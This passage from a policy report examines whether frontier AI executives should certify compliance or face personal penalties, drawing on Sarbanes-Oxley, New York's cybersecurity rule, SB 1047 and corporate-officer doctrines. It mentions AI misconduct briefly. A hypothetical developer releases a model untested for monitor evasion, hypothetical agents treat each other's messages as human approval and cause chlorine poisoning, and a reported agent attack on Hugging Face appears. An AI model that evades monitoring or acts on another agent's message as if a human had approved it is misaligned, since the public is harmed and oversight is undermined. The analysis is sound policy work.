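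- **Controls:** the company's arrangements for keeping its commitments, and for noticing when it has broken one, work.
- **Compliance:** the company did what the law and its own framework required.

Existing laws combine certifications of truth, controls and compliance in different ways. An executive can honestly certify that a report is true while knowing very little. Certifying the company's controls honestly requires that someone has tested them. A certification of compliance covers the whole company's conduct, so it can be false even if the signer was careful and sincere.

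| Law | Who signs | Truth | Controls | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302** | Chief executive and finance chief | Yes, to the signer's knowledge | Yes | No |
| **Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404** | No separate signature; management reports | No | Yes | No |
| **Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906** | Chief executive and finance chief | Yes | No | Only that the report meets securities law |
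| **New York cybersecurity rule** | Top executive and security chief | No | No | Yes, or an admission of non-compliance |
| **Clean Air Act, Title V** | A "responsible official" | Yes, after reasonable inquiry | No | Yes, for each term of a permit |
| **California SB 1047 (vetoed)** | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | No | No | Yes, with an account of how the signer checked |

The British directors who sign modern slavery statements certify almost nothing of the kind.

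### Signatures on company accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, had told Congress that he knew of no wrongdoing, and the act was meant to make that defence harder to use.

Under section 302, the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company must sign a certification with each quarterly and annual report. They state that they:

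- have read the report;
- know of no material falsehood or misleading omission in it, and believe that the accounts fairly present the company's finances;
- are responsible for the company's controls, designed them so that important information reaches the top, and have recently evaluated them;
- have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with an important role in the controls.

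The statements about controls matter most, because without them an executive could avoid hearing bad news and still sign truthfully. An executive who has taken responsibility for getting information to the top has less excuse for not knowing it.

Section 404 adds a yearly report in which management assesses whether the controls over financial reporting were effective at year-end. At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on those controls. Management may not call the controls effective if it finds even one material weakness, meaning a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will not prevent or catch a material error in the accounts in time.

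Section 906 makes false certification a crime. The two executives must certify that the report fully complies with the securities laws' reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who signs knowing this is untrue faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is wilful. The certification of compliance covers only the report. The chief executive of a company that dumped waste in a river all year could still sign truthfully, as long as the report disclosed whatever investors were entitled to know.

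Few chief executives can check a large company's accounts personally, so companies built chains of internal sign-offs, often called sub-certifications. The finance head of each division signs for its figures, regional managers sign for theirs, and the chief executive relies on their signatures. The act doesn't require these chains. A similar chain at Larkmoor might have caught the missing biological-weapons evaluation, because the release manager would have had to attach the result for L-4 and might have noticed that the sheet was for L-3. A chain can also protect the chief executive, who can present the signatures as proof of having asked.

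### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the act. The company, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama, had inflated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against Scrushy. One of them, Weston Smith, said he had balked at signing the accounts in August 2002 because of the new law, though he eventually signed.

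Scrushy's lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had carried out the fraud and hidden it from him. In June 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. Four years later, a state judge hearing a shareholders' lawsuit found that he had known about the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The lower standard of proof in the civil case probably explains much of the difference.

The certification seems to have been of some use even though Scrushy was acquitted. Smith's hesitation suggests that at least one signer took the threat of prison seriously, and the signatures helped prosecutors convict lower-ranking people. But prosecutors had to prove what Scrushy knew, and his signature couldn't prove that. An AI developer's chief executive could also claim not to have known, and with more justification, because many of the relevant facts are about experiments that few executives could interpret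 without help.

Researchers have also tested whether investors learned anything from the signatures. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 of the largest American companies to swear to their recent accounts, most of them by 14 August. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, compared companies that certified on time with those that did not and found no significant difference in how the market reacted. Investors may have worked out beforehand which accounts were suspect.

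Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found a different result for 42 banking groups, whose shares rose on average when their CEOs certified their financial statements. Banks are hard for outsiders to value, so a CEO's signature may be more informative there. Frontier AI developers are even harder for outsiders to assess, which gives some reason to expect that their executives' signatures would also be informative, but certifying a bank's loan book is very different from certifying a test of whether a model deceives its monitors.

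Certifications of controls have a worse record. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. Most of the others had told investors that their controls were effective, and discovered or admitted the weaknesses only later.

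### New York's choice between certifying and confessing

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) asks for a certification of compliance. Its cybersecurity rule, which dates from 2017, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms that it licenses. By 15 April each year, a firm must file one of two documents about the previous calendar year:

- a certification that it "materially complied" with the rule, based on records good enough to demonstrate this;
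- an acknowledgement that it did not, which identifies every section it failed to meet, describes how badly, and either gives a timetable for repairs or confirms that the firm has finished them.

The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign. Requiring both signatures is sensible because the security officer knows what needs fixing, the top executive controls the money to fix it, and neither can later claim that the other didn't mention a problem. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years.

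The option to report noncompliance dates from November 2023, when DFS amended the rule. Before then, the form offered only a certification of compliance, and several firms signed it falsely. In 2021 DFS fined National Securities, a brokerage, $3 million, partly because it had certified compliance for 2019 without fully introducing multi-factor authentication, an extra login step that stops a thief who has only a password. Two insurers, First Unum and Paul Revere, paid $1.8 million over a similar false certification. In 2022 the cruise company Carnival, which was licensed to sell insurance, paid $5 million after certifying compliance for three years in which it had not complied.

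In each case the company paid, not the person who signed. The false statements were also unusually easy to disprove, because a login system either requires a second factor or does not.

An AI developer would need the option to admit noncompliance even more than a bank does. Suppose a developer has 40 commitments and a 98% chance of keeping each one in a given year, independently of the others. Its chance of keeping all 40 is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so a careful company would break at least one commitment in more than half of all years. If the form allowed only "we complied", most of the responses would be false or depend on a very generous reading of "materially", which the rule does not define. The rule also does not promise leniency to a firm that admits noncompliance, so some temptation to certify compliance remains.

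DFS will also administer the RAISE Act, through its new AI office. It already has a form, a filing system and lawyers who have handled false certifications, so requiring AI developers to sign a yearly statement would be a fairly small addition, if the office has the power to do so. Publishing the statements would be a bigger change, because the cybersecurity filings go only to DFS.

### Factory permits

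American pollution law requires compliance certifications that the public can read. Under Title V of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990, a large factory or power station needs an operating permit that lists all its air pollution duties in one document. At least once a year, the plant must certify its compliance with each term of the permit, state how it determined this and whether its monitoring was continuous or intermittent, and identify every deviation.

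A "responsible official" must sign, which at a corporation usually means the president, a vice-president in charge of a main part of the business, or the manager of a sufficiently large plant. The official certifies that the document is true, accurate and complete, "based on information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry". This standard is stricter than the Sarbanes-Oxley one, under which signers certify that they know of nothing wrong, but it falls short of a guarantee. A signer who asked nobody has signed falsely, even if they sincerely believed every word. A knowingly false certification can bring up to two years in prison.

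Certifying compliance term by term suits AI frameworks well, and the status entries in an annual compliance report would already work that way. The Title V scheme does have weaknesses. In a 2005 review, the EPA's inspector general listed annual compliance certifications among five aspects of Title V permits that needed attention. A certification is also only as reliable as the plant's monitoring. A plant that measures its emissions for one hour a year can certify compliance for the whole year without knowing whether it complied the rest of the time.

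### The signature in SB 1047

California came close to requiring a similar signature from AI executives. The June 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) called for an "annual certification under penalty of perjury" that the developer had complied with the bill's safety duties. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign it. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed the certifications and published a summary of its findings.

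The threat of perjury charges alarmed the industry. Under California law, perjury means wilfully stating as true a material matter that one knows to be false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the meaning of perjury among the points that opponents had misrepresented. Opponents still had some reason to worry, because the June text also let a developer exempt a model from most duties before training it by certifying, under penalty of perjury, why the model would not have dangerous capabilities. Only the stated reasons were under oath, and the bill forgave a good-faith error if the developer reported it promptly and stopped operating the model until it complied. Even so, few engineers would want to swear to claims about a model that does not exist yet.

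The August amendments to SB 1047 removed the threat of perjury. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* describes the change as replacing criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, and reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he had accepted several reasonable proposals from Anthropic. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that certifications became "statements of compliance", which went to the attorney general because the amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division.

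The bill that the California Legislature passed is weaker than that description suggests. Its main civil penalty for developers would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the penalty was capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a model at the bill's $100 million cost threshold. If an executive signed a false statement about a skipped test that hurt nobody, the company would not have faced this penalty. The attorney general could have asked for a court order, and Calvin notes that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still have applied.

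The passed bill's signature requirement was better in other ways. The signer had to describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials they had reviewed, the tests behind the statement and the contact details of any outsiders they relied on. The June text required none of this. Such a rule would have made Scrushy's defence harder, because a chief executive who had reviewed nothing would have had to say so in writing or lie.

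The safety protocol had to state its requirements objectively enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement, and an executive's signature adds little if the protocol is vague. The developer also had to name senior people responsible for making staff comply. Its first compliance statement was due within 30 days of using a model for anything beyond training and evaluation, which would have covered serious internal use as well as release.

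The signer also had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. That assessment is useful to require of an executive, but after the Ninth Circuit's climate ruling it would also be the part most open to a free-speech challenge, because it calls for a prediction. The public would have seen redacted protocols and audit reports, but the bill did not require anyone to publish the signed statement.

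Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, kept the requirement to publish a framework but dropped the requirement that an executive sign for compliance.

### The White House accord

Two years to the day after the veto, leaders of six AI companies joined President Donald Trump in signing the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

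*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. The first is a set of internal controls over models' capabilities and alignment, including some to stop models from hacking into systems. The other three layers, for which the companies later set dates, are an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. Their job is to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.

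The accord creates no legal duty or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes him comparing it to a constitution. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised them. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre, said in the same article that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

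The accord differs from a certification in more than its lack of a penalty. The six executives promised to act in the future and asserted nothing about what their companies had already done. If one of the companies never hires an auditor, its leader will have broken a promise to the president but won't have made a false statement of fact that a prosecutor could use.

The accord could still make a real certification easier to sign. The internal team and the board committee would produce the evidence an executive needs before vouching for controls. The companies' January 2027 deadline for minimum internal standards is also about the earliest those controls could sensibly be tested. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify" the steps. A legislature could do so by requiring each chief executive to certify every year that the four layers existed and worked.

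### Wording for an AI developer

Larkmoor's certifications for 2027 might read as follows. The description of checks comes from SB 1047, the definition of a weakness comes from the rules under section 404, and the admission of breaches comes from New York.

| Form | Wording | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth** | "I have read Larkmoor's compliance report for 2027. Annex A lists the people I questioned and the records I read. I know of no false statement in the report on a material matter, and of no omission that makes it misleading." | Chief executive and head of research |
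| **Controls** | "I am responsible for the controls that should ensure Larkmoor keeps its commitments and detects any breach. People from outside the research and product teams tested them in November and December 2027. On 31 December 2027, apart from the weaknesses in Annex B, they left no reasonable possibility that Larkmoor would break a material commitment and fail to detect it within 14 days." | Chief executive and chief risk officer |
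| **Compliance** | "During 2027 Larkmoor complied in all material respects with SB 53 and with every binding commitment in the version of its framework then in force, except for the breaches in Annex C. Annex C states how and by when we will correct each one." | Chief executive and head of research |

The head of research signs for compliance because that person is responsible for the risk and could have delayed L-4. SB 1047 would have accepted the chief technology officer's signature alone, so a chief executive could have overruled a safety objection and left someone else to sign for the result.

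The controls certification covers the state of the controls on a single day. Larkmoor had fixed its release process well before December, so the chief executive could truthfully certify the controls without mentioning L-4. The compliance certification covers the whole year and must list the lapse in Annex C. If a legislature required only a controls certification, companies could fix their controls in the autumn and not disclose earlier lapses.

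None of the three certifies that Larkmoor's models are safe, which an executive could no more vouch for than an auditor could.

### A flaw nobody had tested for

Larkmoor released another model, L-7, in October 2027, and its executives signed the three certifications on 15 March 2028. On 2 May, two neighbouring water companies were using L-7 agents to adjust their treatment plants. The agents exchanged messages, each mistook the other's message for a human operator's approval, and together they raised the chlorine dose until 60 people needed hospital treatment. Larkmoor had run every test in its framework before release, but none of them involved two copies of a model working for different customers.

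All three certifications were true. The report described the tests Larkmoor had run, the controls had ensured that it ran them, and the company had kept its commitments on L-7. The framework was inadequate, but nobody had certified that it was adequate. Relatives of the injured would find this hard to accept, and they might well win a negligence case, which would depend on what a careful developer should have tested. The certifications would help them little except as a dated record of what Larkmoor had and hadn't examined.

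Changing one fact at a time produces different answers. Assume here that Larkmoor's framework also promises to investigate every safety warning within 30 days.

| What else was true | Truth | Controls | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew of the flaw, and Larkmoor had promised no such test | True | True | True |
| Larkmoor had promised to test agents together; staff skipped the test and recorded it as done | True, if the signers made proper inquiries | False | False |
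| An engineer warned of the flaw in October 2027, and the warning sat unread in a queue | True, if the signers made proper inquiries | False | False |
| The chief executive read the engineer's warning in October, did nothing, and left it out of the report | False | Possibly true | False |

When staff faked the test record, the published report was false, but the truth certification was still accurate because the signers said only that they knew of no falsehood. Scrushy's jury had to consider this gap. The controls certification closes most of it, because a company that takes months to discover that a promised test never happened plainly had weak controls, whatever its chief executive knew.

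The chief executive who read the warning and buried it is the worst of the four, yet may have signed a true statement about controls, because the controls were meant to bring warnings to the top and this one got there. Only the certifications of truth and compliance cover this case, which is also the one where a prosecutor could most easily prove knowledge.

The executives who were deceived about the test would probably have the good-faith defence in the three state laws, while the one who buried the warning would not.

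The answers also depend on how Larkmoor worded its promises. If its framework had promised to test for "all reasonably foreseeable hazards", the truth of the compliance certification for L-7 would depend on whether somebody should have foreseen two agents mistaking each other for people. After the accident, many experts would say somebody should have. SB 1047 would have created the same difficulty, because signers would have certified compliance with a section that included a duty to take reasonable care. Such wording gives executives a reason to think beyond the checklist. But it also prevents them from knowing whether the statement is true when they sign it, which would make punishing them for false certification hard to justify.

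### Paperwork and honesty

Critics often complain that certification creates paperwork, and Sarbanes-Oxley offers plenty of evidence for this. When the SEC wrote the rules for section 404 in 2003, it estimated that they would cost companies an average of about $91,000 a year, not counting the auditor's fee. Its 2009 study put the average at about $2.3 million for companies that needed an auditor's opinion, even after reforms to reduce the cost. A large AI developer could easily afford that, but few of its people understand its safety tests, and any time they spend on certification paperwork is time they can't spend testing models.

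Long chains of sign-offs can also make the final signature less informative. If 60 managers each sign a standard sentence every quarter, most will stop reading it, and the chief executive will be relying on signatures given out of habit. Larkmoor could limit the chain to people who made a decision, such as approving a release or waiving a test, and have each of them attach the record they relied on. For 40 commitments, this might mean a dozen people signing once a year. SB 1047's requirement that signers describe their checks would also help, because executives who relied only on their subordinates' signatures would have to say so publicly, which would look bad.

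Some people defend signatures by arguing that signing makes a person more honest. The best-known evidence was a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It reported that people filled in forms more truthfully if they signed at the top, before answering, than if they signed at the bottom. Several government agencies tried the idea. In 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues published six further studies, including a close replication with 1,235 people, and found no effect. A year later the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated data in the 2012 paper's experiment on car insurance customers, and the journal retracted the paper.

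The retraction leaves open whether signing has any effect, because the paper's main claim was about where on the form to sign. But it removes the best reason to expect signing alone to improve an executive's conscience. A legislature would do better to rely on what the executive must do before signing, such as asking the head of research for the L-4 result and waiting until someone finds it.

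## Personal penalties for executives

Certification laws punish executives who sign false statements. Larkmoor's chief executive launched L-5 before staff had finished testing whether it could evade monitoring, but could describe that decision truthfully in the annual report and sign it without risking punishment under such a law. Some critics of AI companies want a penalty for the decision itself. A legislature that agreed would have to decide how much fault to require and how severe the penalty should be.

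### Fault and punishment

The table applies four standards of fault to the L-5 launch, starting with the easiest to prove.

| Standard | What an enforcer must show | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| **Liability without fault** | L-5 went out untested while the chief executive was in charge | The SEC can take back a chief executive's bonus after someone else's misconduct distorts the accounts |
| **Failure to take reasonable steps** | The chief executive did less than a competent person in that job would have done | Fines on senior British bankers |
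| **Knowledge** | The chief executive knew that the tests were unfinished | Prison for knowingly false Clean Air Act certifications |
| **Wilfulness** | The chief executive knew that the launch was unlawful and went ahead | The longest sentences for false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley |

The four main sanctions for executives are fines, bans, recovery of pay and prison. Fines are the simplest, but someone else may pay them. A ban stops a reckless executive from moving to another developer, but it requires a regulator that controls who may hold the job, and no regulator does this for frontier AI. Recovering pay takes back the bonus an executive earned from a risky decision. A rich executive can treat the first three as financial losses, but not prison.

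Courts usually require greater fault before imposing harsher punishment. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties. The best-known of these offences are in American food and drug law, under which executives have gone to prison.

### Rats, eggs and responsible officers

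Joseph Dotterweich ran a small company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some of the drugs were mislabelled or below strength. The jury could not agree on whether the company was guilty, but it convicted Dotterweich, although nobody showed that he knew about the shipments. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction 5–4 in 1943. It reasoned that customers cannot test their own medicine, so the law may place the risk on people who have a "responsible relation" to the danger. Lawyers now call this rule the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

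*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the doctrine at a much larger company, a supermarket chain called Acme Markets with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to its president, John Park. His staff told him that the local manager was dealing with it, but the inspectors came back months later and found more evidence of rats. Park argued that he had delegated the job to people he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. An officer can avoid liability by showing that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation. Park couldn't show this, partly because he had received a similar warning about a warehouse in Philadelphia.

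The penalties were heavier for Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, who ran the Iowa egg company behind a 2010 salmonella outbreak that may have made 56,000 people ill. Both pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The government accepted that it had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated when they were sold, but a judge sentenced each man to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. On appeal, they argued that the Constitution forbids imprisoning people for what others did. In 2016 a divided appeals court rejected this argument, holding that the law punished the DeCosters for their own failure to prevent the outbreak. That reasoning moves the doctrine closer to a reasonable-steps standard, at least in cases involving prison.

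The doctrine would fit the Larkmoor case closely, because the chief executive had the authority to postpone L-5 and received a warning from the head of research. But a prosecutor needs a statute that makes the underlying violation a crime, and the three state laws on frontier AI impose only civil fines on the developer. The doctrine might still apply to an AI executive if the company sold a model as software for diagnosing disease, because federal law regulates such software as a medical device.

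### Oversight duties in Delaware

Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are both incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a separate route to personal liability. It starts with *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after allegations of illegal payments to doctors. The court said directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. Later decisions made directors liable if they set up no such system, or if they had one and consciously ignored the problems it reported. A shareholder has to prove bad faith, not just carelessness. The *Caremark* judge called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

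*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed how a shareholder could get past the first obstacle. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received alarming test results for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to report such results to it. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with ordinary food regulations, but Delaware's Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

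Prosecutors separately charged Blue Bell's former president, Paul Kruse, with fraud for allegedly hiding the contamination. That charge required proof of intent, and the jury could not reach a verdict. Kruse later pleaded guilty to a food safety misdemeanour that required no such proof, and was fined $100,000.

In the 2023 *McDonald's* case, a Delaware judge held that officers, like directors, have oversight duties, though only within their own areas. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Bloomberg Government's *C-Suite's Rising Legal Exposure Demands Stronger Safeguards* (2025), written by two White & Case lawyers, says that courts have begun applying the ruling to other senior posts. By the same logic, a head of research who saw repeated evidence of skipped safety tests would have to act on it or tell the board.

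California's SB 53 probably makes such a claim easier to bring. Delaware courts are reluctant to second-guess the business risks a company takes, but they expect directors to monitor whether the company obeys the law. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a board that never asks whether staff do so is neglecting a legal duty. Safety is also arguably as central to a frontier developer as food safety was to the ice cream maker Blue Bell.

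The remedy is poorly suited to protecting the public, though. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, not the people it hurt. If skipping a test made the company money and harmed only outsiders, shareholders may have little reason to sue. A company can also reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX did in Texas in 2024.

### Britain's second-chance offences

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 contains criminal offences for senior managers, but most apply only after Ofcom, the communications regulator, has told the company exactly what to do. Ofcom can demand information from an online service and require it to name a senior manager who will make sure it answers. If the company then commits an offence, for example by sending false information, the named manager is guilty too unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The most serious of these offences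 carry up to two years in prison.

Child safety rules are enforced in a similar way. Ofcom first investigates and issues a decision stating what the company must fix. If the company ignores certain requirements in that decision without a reasonable excuse, it commits a crime. An officer who agreed to this, knowingly allowed it, or let it happen through neglect also commits a crime.

Penalizing executives only after their company disobeys a written order gives them fair warning. They don't have to guess what a vague duty to manage risk requires, and the company has time to comply. The drawback is that executives aren't personally punished for the first breach, and a chance to correct it does little good if it has already helped somebody release a pathogen.

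Some AI executives could already face personal penalties under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom treats a chatbot that searches several websites as a search service, so the company behind it must answer Ofcom's questions truthfully. But the act covers illegal content and the protection of children, so nobody at Larkmoor would have broken it by launching L-5 early.

### Who is within reach today

| Route | Fault required | Sanction | Reach at AI developers in December 2026 |
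|---|---|---|---|
| **California, New York and Illinois AI laws** | None for most duties | Civil fine on the developer | No executives |
| **Responsible corporate officer doctrine** | Authority to prevent the violation | Fine or up to a year in prison for a first offence | Only where food, drug or similar law covers the product |
| **Delaware oversight duties** | Bad faith | Damages, paid to the company | Directors and officers of Delaware companies |
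| **UK Online Safety Act** | Neglect or failure to take reasonable steps, for most routes | Fine or up to two years in prison | Managers of services that the act covers |
| **Obstruction of a federal investigation** | Deliberate concealment | Fine or prison | Anyone who hides an incident from investigators |

In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstruction and of concealing a crime, and he received three years' probation. Hackers had stolen data on 57 million people from Uber in 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's security. Sullivan arranged to pay them $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. An AI executive who hid a break-in by a model from investigators could face similar charges, although the concealment charge would require that somebody had committed a crime.

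That last condition is a problem when the intruder is a model. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that it may be unclear under existing law who is liable. Investigators found that around 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Slabe argues that the attack was a crime in substance but not in law, because hacking offences require a guilty mind, an AI agent is not a legal person, and no human had decided to break in.

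Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill to close this gap. It would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news report, an operator would be liable if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage, and a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking (葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley, a Republican, argued for company liability, against the position of the White House and much of his party (Roll Call (2026), *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

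Every frontier developer now knows that its models can hack, so cases against developers would depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Murphy said executives could go to jail, but the reported summary refers only to developers and operators, and prosecutors might still have to prove an executive's personal role in the failure.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is harsher. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a document from Sanders' office, lists up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or evade the bill's bans and pauses, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill punishes people for building forbidden systems, so it would do little about an executive who carelessly builds a permitted one.

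### The advocates' case

Outside Congress, Giorgos Tsetis, an investor in Anthropic and xAI, has called for personal penalties. He co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026), he recalls that his legal responsibility for the supplements kept him awake at night, and says that this was good for the company. Dotterweich and Park were convicted under the same federal law that covers supplements. Tsetis wants penalties for executives who release systems they know to be seriously risky, under-resource or ignore their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public, rather than for every failure. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

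The economist Dean Baker argues in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (2026) that existing criminal law is enough if state prosecutors are willing to use it. He imagines an AI system hacking a city's traffic lights or falsifying a drug trial, and wants the heads of AI companies to know that they could spend years in prison for such a disaster. He compares them to drunk drivers, who endanger others by choice.

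The comparison with drunk driving is useful but imperfect. Driving drunk is a crime even if nobody is hit, whereas Baker's examples all involve penalties after a disaster. Drivers also have a legal alcohol limit, but executives have no comparable threshold for how much testing is enough. Even after a disaster, existing law does not always lead to penalties for individuals. After the utility PG&E's equipment started a wildfire that destroyed the town of Paradise, California, the company pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. It paid a fine of about $3.5 million, and prosecutors charged no individual.

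Personal penalties are worth having only if fines on companies are inadequate, executives control the dangerous decisions, personal risk changes what they decide, and the side effects are tolerable.

### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of that revenue, and the $3 million that Illinois can charge for a repeat violation equals 23 minutes. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a company's turnover in the previous year, which equals about 11 days of that year's revenue, or fewer days of current revenue if the company is growing fast.

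A company that thinks only about money will break a rule if the gain, *G*, is greater than the fine, *F*, multiplied by the probability, *p*, that it is caught and fined. The fine therefore deters such a company only if *F* > *G*/*p*. If the probability is one in ten, the fine has to be more than ten times the gain.

Suppose Larkmoor has $10 billion in yearly revenue, and L-5 will earn $50 million in profit each week until a rival's model replaces it. Larkmoor can launch L-5 a week early by skipping the last tests, and gain an extra $50 million in profit.

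| Maximum fine | Expected cost if the chance of a fine is 10% | Expected cost if it is 50% | Chance at which breaking the rule stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$1 million (California)** | $100,000 | $500,000 | Never |
| **$3 million (Illinois, repeat violation)** | $300,000 | $1.5 million | Never |
| **$300 million (EU, 3% of turnover)** | $30 million | $150 million | About 17% |

Even if California caught and fined Larkmoor every time, it would still gain $49 million by launching early. The European fine deters Larkmoor only if it expects to be caught more than one time in six. Better detection would help in Europe but would make no difference in California unless a court counted at least 50 separate violations.

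The calculation leaves out other costs of getting caught, such as lost customers, lawsuits and staff who quit. If those came to $500 million, a 10% chance of exposure would be enough to deter the early launch, even without a fine. The state fines are too small by themselves, but a developer with a reputation to lose may still comply.

This part of the argument supports larger fines on companies as much as fines on executives. Congress has at least one proposal for larger company fines, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would allow up to $20 million a day, according to Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*. That is about 11% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter.

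Personal fines need to be large too. If Larkmoor's chief executive owns 2% of the company, the early launch makes them about $1 million richer. With a 10% chance of a penalty, a personal fine would have to exceed $10 million to outweigh that gain. The fine on TSB's former chief information officer was about 1% of that.

Financial penalties only deter a company up to the amount it can pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that Hurricane Katrina cost about $125 billion and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States perhaps $16 trillion. A company that might cause damage on the scale of the pandemic couldn't pay for all of it, so it has no financial reason to care about the rest. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The threat of prison still deters its executives, even if the company would go bankrupt.

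### Control over the decision

Executives control release dates, safety budgets and whether anyone may overrule the safety team. Everything on Tsetis's list is a decision of this kind. Executives have less control over what a model does once it is running. No executive at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, and the people who approved a test with reduced safeguards and decided how carefully to isolate it from the internet may have been engineers several levels below the board.

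Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, finds that harm from AI can generally be traced to failures such as those in design, testing, deployment or supervision. But these are failures of the company, and often the sum of many small ones. Control is therefore a good reason to hold an executive liable for launching L-5 over an objection, but a poor reason to hold one liable when a contractor misconfigures a server.

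Competition weakens control in another way. Friedman quotes Elon Musk as saying that he held back on AI until he concluded that it would happen with or without him, and that it was now "pedal to the metal". An executive who believes AI will happen regardless may feel that delay would only give the market to someone less careful. A personal penalty for executives at every American developer would reduce this pressure, because their American rivals would face it too, though executives in other countries might not.

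### Whether personal risk changes decisions

The best general evidence comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. It sorted the measures studied into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and mixtures of these. Regulatory policy was the only measure that significantly reduced offending by companies when used alone, and its effect varied between studies. No measure used alone had a significant effect on individuals, but mixtures consistently deterred both individuals and companies.

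This suggests that a prison clause may not be enough on its own. The researchers recommend combining regular inspections with some cooperation or education, and expect a mixture of measures to work best. A personal penalty might be a useful part of that mixture, but the review doesn't show how much it would add. Punitive sanctions may look weak partly because courts rarely impose them.

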